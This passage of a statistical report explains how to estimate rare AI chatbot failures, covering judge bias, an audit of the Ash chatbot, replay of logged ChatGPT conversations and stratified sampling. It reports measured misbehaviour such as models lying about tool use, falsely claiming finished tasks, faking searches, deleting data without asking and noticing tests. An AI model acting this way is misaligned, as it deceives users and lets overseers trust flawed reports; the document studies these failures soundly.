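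In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers, even within one subject. He measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In his simulations, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers could make the comparison between them worse than using the judge's raw labels.

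Sensitivity and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. The researchers point out that this figure can't be used directly to correct an estimate of the share of defective turns, because one type of defect may affect many turns. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, although there were defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from a judge that never flags anything.

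### The Ash audit

The 600 conversations were a check on a larger study of how often Ash fails people at risk. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should mention crisis resources, such as the US crisis line 988, when a user seems to be in danger. A separate classifier scans users' messages and can show a banner with similar information. Stamatis and colleagues counted a failure when someone expressed suicidal thoughts or self-injury and neither safeguard offered crisis resources.

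The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. The judge labelled each conversation four times. The researchers instructed it not to flag people who only described past suicidal thoughts, or who were resisting urges to harm themselves and had ways to cope. Two psychologists reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. For the September sample, one flag in four runs was enough to trigger a review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle, so the researchers required three flags for the December sample.

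| Stage | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge raised enough flags | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Safety classifier had also detected a risk | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed the conversation | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

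All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, a user wanted to cut herself, and Ash calmed her without mentioning any resources. She left positive feedback saying the urge had gone away, and she had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. It is debatable whether that last response was bad. The measure records only whether users received crisis resources, so a poor conversation that includes a phone number also counts as a success.

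Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. But clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 264 of the 800, so this isn't the rate at which Ash fails people at risk. The methods section defines the main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed cases without crisis resources, which would be 3 out of 80, or 3.75%.

The higher figure overstates the problem, because the 80 exclude every case that the safety classifier caught. If all 456 of those cases were genuine, the rate would be 3 out of 536, or about 0.6%. The clinicians didn't review them, so the failure rate among the cases the judge found could be anywhere from 0.6% to nearly 3.75%, before allowing for chance.

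The judge may also have missed some cases. In September, clinicians reviewed conversations with one or two flags when the safety classifier hadn't detected a risk, and they found no failures among the 318 conversations with that many flags. This suggests that raising the threshold in December did not hide many failures. If the judge's sensitivity were 54%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the researchers estimate that the 20,000 conversations would contain about 5.5 failures rather than 3. Unusual language is a particular worry. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. The safety classifier missed messages written in the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

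Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth receives research funding from it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. The researchers still counted all three doubtful cases as failures, and they had clinicians label a random sample without seeing the judge's answers. Few other audits of chatbot logs include such a sample, which lets readers recalculate the rates.

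### What no failures in 600 conversations can rule out

The clinicians found no failures in the random sample of 600. Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate across all conversations is below 3/600, or 0.5%.

This limit is correct but much less reassuring than it seems, because only 1% of the sampled conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Even if Ash had never offered crisis resources, its overall failure rate would have been about 1%. The 0.5% limit therefore rules out failure in nearly all of the conversations involving these risks, but Ash could still have failed in almost half of them.

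For a person at risk, the conditional failure rate matters more, and here the sample contains just 6 relevant conversations. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number. The exact method that the researchers used for the judge's sensitivity gives an upper limit of 46% for 0 failures in 6 cases:

1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.46.

The two limits are consistent, since 46% of 1% is 0.46%. Reading thousands more conversations about sleep or loneliness would clarify the conditional rate only through the few additional cases they contained. To show that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of cases, clinicians would need about 60 confirmed cases without a failure. They would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find that many at a prevalence of 1%, and about 60,000 at 0.1%.

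The 80 confirmed cases from the larger audit provide more information. Three failures in 80 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11% for cases that the safety classifier misses. But the judge had to find these cases first, so the interval doesn't cover conversations that the judge also missed. The random sample does cover them, but it contains too few cases for a precise estimate.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

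Stamatis and colleagues had judge labels for 20,000 conversations and blinded clinician labels for 600. Prediction-powered inference is a method for using both. It starts with the judge's rate in the large set, then subtracts the judge's average error in the small one:

estimate = judge's rate in the large set − (judge's rate − human rate in the small set).

This gives the right answer on average even if the judge is biased, provided that the human-labelled conversations are a random sample from the same log. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

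At the stricter threshold of three flags in four runs, the judge flagged 258 of the September conversations and 224 of the December ones, or 2.41% of the 20,000. In the random sample it flagged 1.83%, while clinicians confirmed 1.0%, so it overcounted by 0.83 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.41% gives an estimate of about 1.6%. The margin of error under the standard formula is ±0.76 points, compared with ±0.80 for the clinicians' 600 labels alone, so adding the judge's 20,000 labels hardly improved the precision.

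A refinement called PPI++ does better by giving less weight to an unreliable judge. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the small set).

With λ at 0, the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the result is the same as before. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, so evaluators can look for the value that gives the most precise one. For Ash, the best value is about 0.53, and the estimate becomes 1.0% + 0.53 × (2.41% − 1.83%), or about 1.3%. The margin of error falls to about ±0.55 percentage points. Multiplying the 2.41% of conversations that the judge flagged by the 6 in 11 flags that clinicians confirmed gives nearly the same estimate.

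*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods mathematically and in simulations. With large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than basic prediction-powered inference. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen when the human-labelled examples come from a different mix of conversations, because prediction-powered inference can then be biased. That objection doesn't apply when the evaluator can draw a random sample from the log.

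The lowest prevalence in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10%, however, and the advantage shrinks when most flags are wrong. Their variance formula implies that, for rare cases and a very large set of judge labels, the share of human labelling that PPI++ saves is approximately

sensitivity × positive predictive value.

For Ash's judge, this is about 1.0 × 0.55, so the judge can replace a little over half of the human labels. For the probe at a prevalence of 0.1%, it is 0.43 × 0.04, or about 2%. If an evaluator needed people to read 96,000 conversations without the probe, they would still need to read about 94,000 with it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, and these formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions carry no information.

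The human sample is also needed to estimate how many cases the judge misses. None of the 589 conversations that Ash's judge left unflagged in the random sample was a case, but by the rule of three, up to 0.5% of unflagged conversations could be. In the full set of 20,000, that would be about 100 missed cases, compared with about 260 estimated from the flags. The ±0.55 margin largely excludes this possibility because the formula assumes that the miss rate in the full log is exactly zero, as it was in the sample.

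Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested whether such margins are reliable when cases are rare. They used 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.16%, were fraudulent. They knew every true label, so they could repeatedly hide most of them, compute an interval from the rest, and check whether it contained the true rate. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, a random sample contained an average of 5.6 frauds, about as many as the clinicians found for Ash. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.1% of the time, both for prediction-powered inference and for a plain random sample.

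The intervals' coverage fell to between 63% and 82%, depending on the method, when a model chose which transactions to label by favouring those it was unsure about. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. A judge that confidently overlooks indirect or coded messages could cause the same problem in a chat log, and the evaluator would have no sign from the narrow interval that anything was missing.

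## Replaying a random sample of logged conversations with a new model

Before a new model is released, evaluators want to know how often it will fail, but usage logs contain only the failures of models people have already used. One way to estimate the new model's failure rate is to replay logged conversations, keeping the start of each and having the new model write the next response. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who call this method deployment simulation, replayed random samples of ChatGPT conversations and compared the predicted failure rates with those they measured after release.

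### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
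4. Fix a judge prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations with the same prompts and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user sends three messages about trouble sleeping and mentions in the fourth that they have taken a double dose of sleeping pills. If the random draw picks the fourth message, the new model answers it after reading the whole conversation up to that point, including the old model's three replies. If the draw picks the second message, the new model answers only a question about sleep, because the user hasn't mentioned the pills yet.

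Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven kinds involve harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine involve deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered predictions in March 2026, before that model's release, then improved their software and registered new ones in April, before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

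### Forecasts compared with real failure rates

OpenAI's usual pre-release test, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only difficult ones. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI built it around cases where its existing models weren't yet responding well. Failures are therefore far more common on it than in real traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 1.3% of the self-harm prompts but gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 production replies, a rate about 350 times lower.

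Replay was better than Challenging Prompts, a hard test, at predicting whether a new model would produce harmful content more or less often than the last one. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time.

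Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which replay got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Three of the 13 concern extremism, where every model had zero failures on the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. None of the 13 involves self-harm, because the real self-harm rate never changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

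The size of a change on the Challenging Prompts was also a poor predictor of the size of the change in production. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, self-harm failures on these prompts fell by about 72%, but the production rate fell by about 26%.

Replay also predicts the failure rate. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, replay would typically predict about 7 or 15.

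Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this simple baseline, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the *K* failures later found in *N* replies:

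score = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A selection of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 replies, shows why:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
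| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from GPT-5.2's rate. But in the three categories closest to personal crises, GPT-5.2's rate was a better forecast than the replay. For emotional dependence, replay predicted a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's.

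These three categories barely affect the overall score because the average mostly reflects common misbehaviour. The difference in scores for fabricated facts is about 700 times as large as the difference for self-harm. An evaluator who cares mainly about rare, serious failures should look at those categories separately.

In eight of the eleven categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. Williams and colleagues suggest that replay is most useful when behaviour changes, which is plausible. However, choosing those categories after the fact favours replay, because it guarantees that the old rates are off by at least that factor. The categories also can't be chosen this way before release, when nobody knows which ones will change.

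Replay predicted rates better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The researchers converted the test scores into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Replay's advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results.

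Chance also limits how much we can conclude from the self-harm forecast. If the forecast came from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the size of that dataset, then 5.5 per 100,000 is about 11 failures. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 3 to 10 per 100,000, which includes both GPT-5.2's real rate and GPT-5.4's.

Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal every error either, because the same judge graded the replays and the real conversations, so its mistakes could make both rates wrong in the same way. If it wrongly failed one harmless reply in 25,000, that would add about 4 failures per 100,000, which is more than GPT-5.4's measured self-harm rate. Williams and colleagues reused judge prompts that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, but they acknowledge that the judge may be imperfect.

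### Why some forecasts were wrong

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking (the table's last row), where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed after the release or because the test conditions differed from the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations users had already had with it. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference between the rate in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the test conditions or from chance. Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2 conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

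The test conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the tests had copied the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. In some categories, the error from the test conditions partly cancelled out the remaining error, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the test conditions were realistic.

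Changes in conversations still affect the failure rate. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's hidden instructions while each model was in use, which could explain some of the variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations would give better forecasts.

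OpenAI used replay again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and compared the results. Flaws in the test conditions should affect both models, so they partly cancel out in the comparison. OpenAI forecast that bad responses about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. When GPT-5.5 answered its own old conversations, the measured failure rates differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

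That report doesn't settle how accurate the newer forecasts are. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and didn't adjust for testing several categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. It had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't check them fairly because it had changed the replay software in the meantime. If developers keep improving the method between forecast and check, outsiders can't build a record of how well it works.

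### Replaying tasks in which the model acts

The conditions of the original conversation are hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other services, often hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since then. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

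Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge saw the real ending of a task alongside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the wrong ending 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of that conversation, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

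For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to measure serious but rare misbehaviour. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so replay can compare models on serious failures that occur about once in a thousand tasks. As OpenAI notes, its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the rates may not apply to those customers.

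### How often models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's responses in real ChatGPT conversations, replays and several standard tests.

They used three measures. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was real or a test. Second, they had monitors read the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, the monitors looked for any thoughts about how graders or overseers would judge it.

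| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Standard tests | 98.9% to 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Standard tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

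This doesn't explain why replay predicted changes better than the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI says tests built from production traffic don't have this problem. The benefit is greater compared with tests that people or models write from scratch.

Replays that involve tools can still look artificial to the model. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared the two models only on tasks where neither showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better result. Astra could still have noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

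In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter wrote that models often suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Both also happen in real use. If a replay without tools leaves them out, the model may suspect a test less often than it would with real users.

### Replaying WildChat instead of private logs

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. They can replay those in WildChat, though these are two to three years old. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

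Estimates from replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but an evaluator who relied on it to choose the safer of two models would often choose wrongly.

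*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider analysis by two members of the same team. Its figures differ from those in the main study because it covers five models and 19 categories. WildChat and production rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When the two researchers ranked the five models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

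Both analyses also measured the error when the judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which companies don't usually show to outsiders. For the deception categories and similar misbehaviour, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the wider one. The increase was larger for some categories, such as concealed uncertainty, where errors roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

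WildChat did much worse on six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the 37 probably comes from a different calculation. It isn't surprising that WildChat did worse on these categories, though, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, 3% were just a greeting, and few involved anything like an agent's work.

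People with private worries may have avoided WildChat, so it may not contain the right number or kind of crises even if overall failure rates match closely.

### WildChat and Petri rank models almost identically

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight.

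Eleven models appeared in both the WildChat and Petri results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests, while Petri's conversations are long and extreme.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two tests agree, but they don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well in high-stakes ones, in which case an inexpensive test on WildChat provides some evidence about serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or refusing badly. In that case, both tests measure general quality, and neither ranking shows which model is safest in a crisis.

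Both explanations predict the agreement, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test would compare WildChat's ranking with a ranking based only on Petri's most serious failures. The eleven models also include older and newer ones, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them similarly.

There are smaller doubts about the comparison too. A judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge, o3, produced nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll also identified some models from their release dates because the published Petri chart left them unnamed.

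### How many crises a random replay contains

Replay predicts overall failure rates. How much it can reveal about the conditional failure rate depends on how many high-stakes conversations are in the sample. OpenAI's October 2025 figures put explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, and possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%. If those rates hold for the sampled messages and each comes from a different person, a random replay would contain roughly these numbers:

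| Replayed messages | With signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | With signs of psychosis or mania | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 7% | 10 | 31% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 4% | 20 | 17% |
| 700,000 | 350 | 1% | 70 | 5% |

The upper limits use the exact binomial method, as in the Ash audit. If 100,000 replays included ten messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and a new model gave no bad replies to them, it could still fail in up to 31% of such cases. These limits are somewhat too low, because some of the ten messages would probably be false alarms.

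GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm was only 3.7 per 100,000 replies. But if 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and all the failures were replies to such messages, the model would be failing in about 7% of those cases.

That 7% is unreliable because the two figures come from different models and dates and use different definitions. The same calculation for delusional beliefs gives 52%, probably because the definitions don't match: a model can reinforce a paranoid belief in someone who shows no signs of psychosis or mania. An evaluator could avoid this problem by having a judge label both the user's situation and the reply in every replayed conversation. The evaluator could then count the high-stakes cases and the failures among them from the same replays, although the judge would make mistakes on both.

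With so few high-stakes cases, a random sample can also fail to show whether a worrying result from a harder test holds in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that August's ChatGPT updates, describes long test conversations in which a model plays a difficult user. In the self-harm conversations, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's rules, against 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, but it didn't say how many conversations it checked. If the real rate rose from 4 to 12 per 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain only about one failure even after the increase.

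### Conversations and replies that the replays left out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose to keep a subject out of their history. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, so the replays don't cover chatbots that other businesses run on OpenAI's models.

The researchers also dropped conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. These would include conversations in which someone uploads blood test results, an eviction notice or a contract and asks what to do. A model might misread a number in such a document and give dangerous advice, and the replays couldn't detect this.

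Replaying a single reply doesn't show what the user would do next. Sharma and colleagues found that delusions often grew as users built on each confirmation from Claude. In a replay, the new model enters such a conversation after the old model has shaped it. A better model might have corrected the belief at the start, so that the user never sent the later messages. A worse one might make an ordinary conversation dangerous over ten replies that each look only slightly wrong. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they describe these experiments as preliminary.

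### Failures too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release could reliably detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, and they accepted a total risk of 5% of missing any of up to ten new kinds. Each kind could then have at most a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than ten times. That requires an average of about 20 cases in 700,000, or about 0.003%.

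The audit found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, but there is little evidence that it would have detected any, because the assumption about ten cases is untested. An audit of replays would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period, and it was fairly common.

OpenAI gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate at which known misbehaviour can be measured. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. A sample of this size may be enough to show that a failure is rare, but not to tell whether it is twice as common with a new model.

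Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A million replays would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. On a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could sample more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correct for the bias. This wouldn't help if a new model can do things that no one asked of the old one, because the old log would contain no conversations in which the failure could occur.

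## Oversampling rare conversations and weighting them back

In a random sample, nearly all the labeled conversations have little at stake. Evaluators can instead use a screener, an inexpensive first classifier, to find likely high-stakes conversations, label more of those, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Survey statisticians have used this approach, called stratified sampling, since the 1930s. It gives much better estimates for the same number of labels, provided that evaluators also label some of the conversations the screener did not flag and know every conversation's chance of selection.

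### Estimating prevalence with a screener

Take a log of a million conversations, 1,000 of them high-stakes. A screener flags 20,000 conversations and catches 900 of the 1,000. The evaluator can afford 10,000 careful labels, which we can assume for now are always right. The screener divides the log into two parts, or strata:

| Part of the log | Conversations | High-stakes conversations | Prevalence |
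|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 900 | 4.5% |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The evaluator knows the numbers in the first column and wants to estimate the total of the second. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, so the estimate would have a relative error of about 32%.

Suppose the evaluator instead labels 5,000 conversations drawn at random from each part. A flagged conversation then has a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for 4 in the log. An unflagged conversation has a 1 in 196 chance, so each one stands for 196. If the labels turn up 225 cases in the flagged part and one in the unflagged part, the estimate is

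225 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 1,096 cases, or 0.11% of the log.

Without the weights, the evaluator would report 226 cases in 10,000 conversations, or 2.26%, which is more than 20 times too high.

This calculation is an example of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Write *y* = 1 for a high-stakes conversation and *y* = 0 for any other, and π for a conversation's chance of selection. Then

estimated number of cases = sum of *y* / π over the sample,

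and dividing by the size of the log gives the prevalence. A case with a 1 in 196 chance of selection adds 196 to the total when it appears and nothing when it doesn't, so on average it adds exactly 1. The same is true of every other case, which makes the estimate right on average however bad the screener is.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, relied on this property to use a badly biased model in a study of toxic comments on news sites. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. Yue and Vance used a model's scores to set each comment's chance of being labelled by people, then weighted the human labels to correct for those chances. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of any weighted sum of the labels, even if the scores are deliberately chosen, using the true labels, to mislead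 the study.

A bad screener does make the estimate less precise. If part *h* of the log contains *N* conversations, of which a share *p* are cases, and the evaluator labels *n* of them, that part contributes

*N*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*

to the variance of the estimated total. (This version ignores a small reduction in error from never drawing the same conversation twice.) In the example, the two contributions are

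- flagged: 20,000² × 0.045 × 0.955 / 5,000 ≈ 3,400;
- unflagged: 980,000² × 0.000102 × 0.9999 / 5,000 ≈ 19,600.

The variances for the flagged and unflagged conversations add up to 23,000, so the standard error is about 152 cases, or 15% of the true total. A simple random sample would need about 43,000 labels to be as precise. About 85% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged conversations, which contain only a tenth of the cases.

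Using the screener's flags to choose which conversations to label saves about 77% of the labels. If the evaluator instead drew a simple random sample and used the flags only to adjust the result, as PPI++ does with a judge's labels, the saving would be roughly sensitivity × positive predictive value, or 0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 4%.

### How to divide the labels

An even split is close to the best one for estimating prevalence. Moving one label into a part of the log reduces that part's variance by about *N*² × *S*² / *n*², where *S* is the standard deviation, √(*p* × (1 − *p*)). If this reduction is larger for one part than for the other, moving a label there improves the estimate. The best split therefore makes the two reductions equal, which happens when each part's number of labels is proportional to *N* × *S*. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

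In the example, *N* × *S* is about 4,100 for the flagged part and 9,900 for the unflagged part, so about 70% of the labels should go to conversations the screener did not flag. On average, the evaluator will find less than one case in this unflagged sample, but needs it to estimate how many cases the screener missed in a very large group.

| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Average number of cases found | Relative error of prevalence |
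|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (simple random sample) | About 9,800 | 10 | 32% |
| 2,950 | 7,050 | 133 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 226 | 15% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 405 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 450 | No valid estimate |

The best split of labels depends on how many cases the screener misses, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. If it caught 990 of the 1,000, the unflagged part should get only about 42% of the labels, and if it caught 500, about 88%. A small pilot study won't give a usable estimate, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no cases, and putting that zero into the formula would wrongly give the unflagged part no labels. Since the even split loses so little precision here, it is a sensible default.

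If the goal is instead to learn how a model responds to people in high-stakes situations, most of the labels should go to flagged conversations. Suppose the model fails in 20% of high-stakes conversations. The ten cases in a simple random sample would give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, whereas the 450 cases found by labelling only flagged conversations would give one of about 2 points. Those 450 cases are also enough to show what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

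However, the result then describes only the high-stakes conversations that the screener flags. Suppose it flags 900 of 1,000, and the model fails in 20% of those. If the failure rate in the other 100 is unknown, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. To calculate even that range, the evaluator has to know that the screener misses about a tenth of cases, which requires labels from the unflagged conversations.

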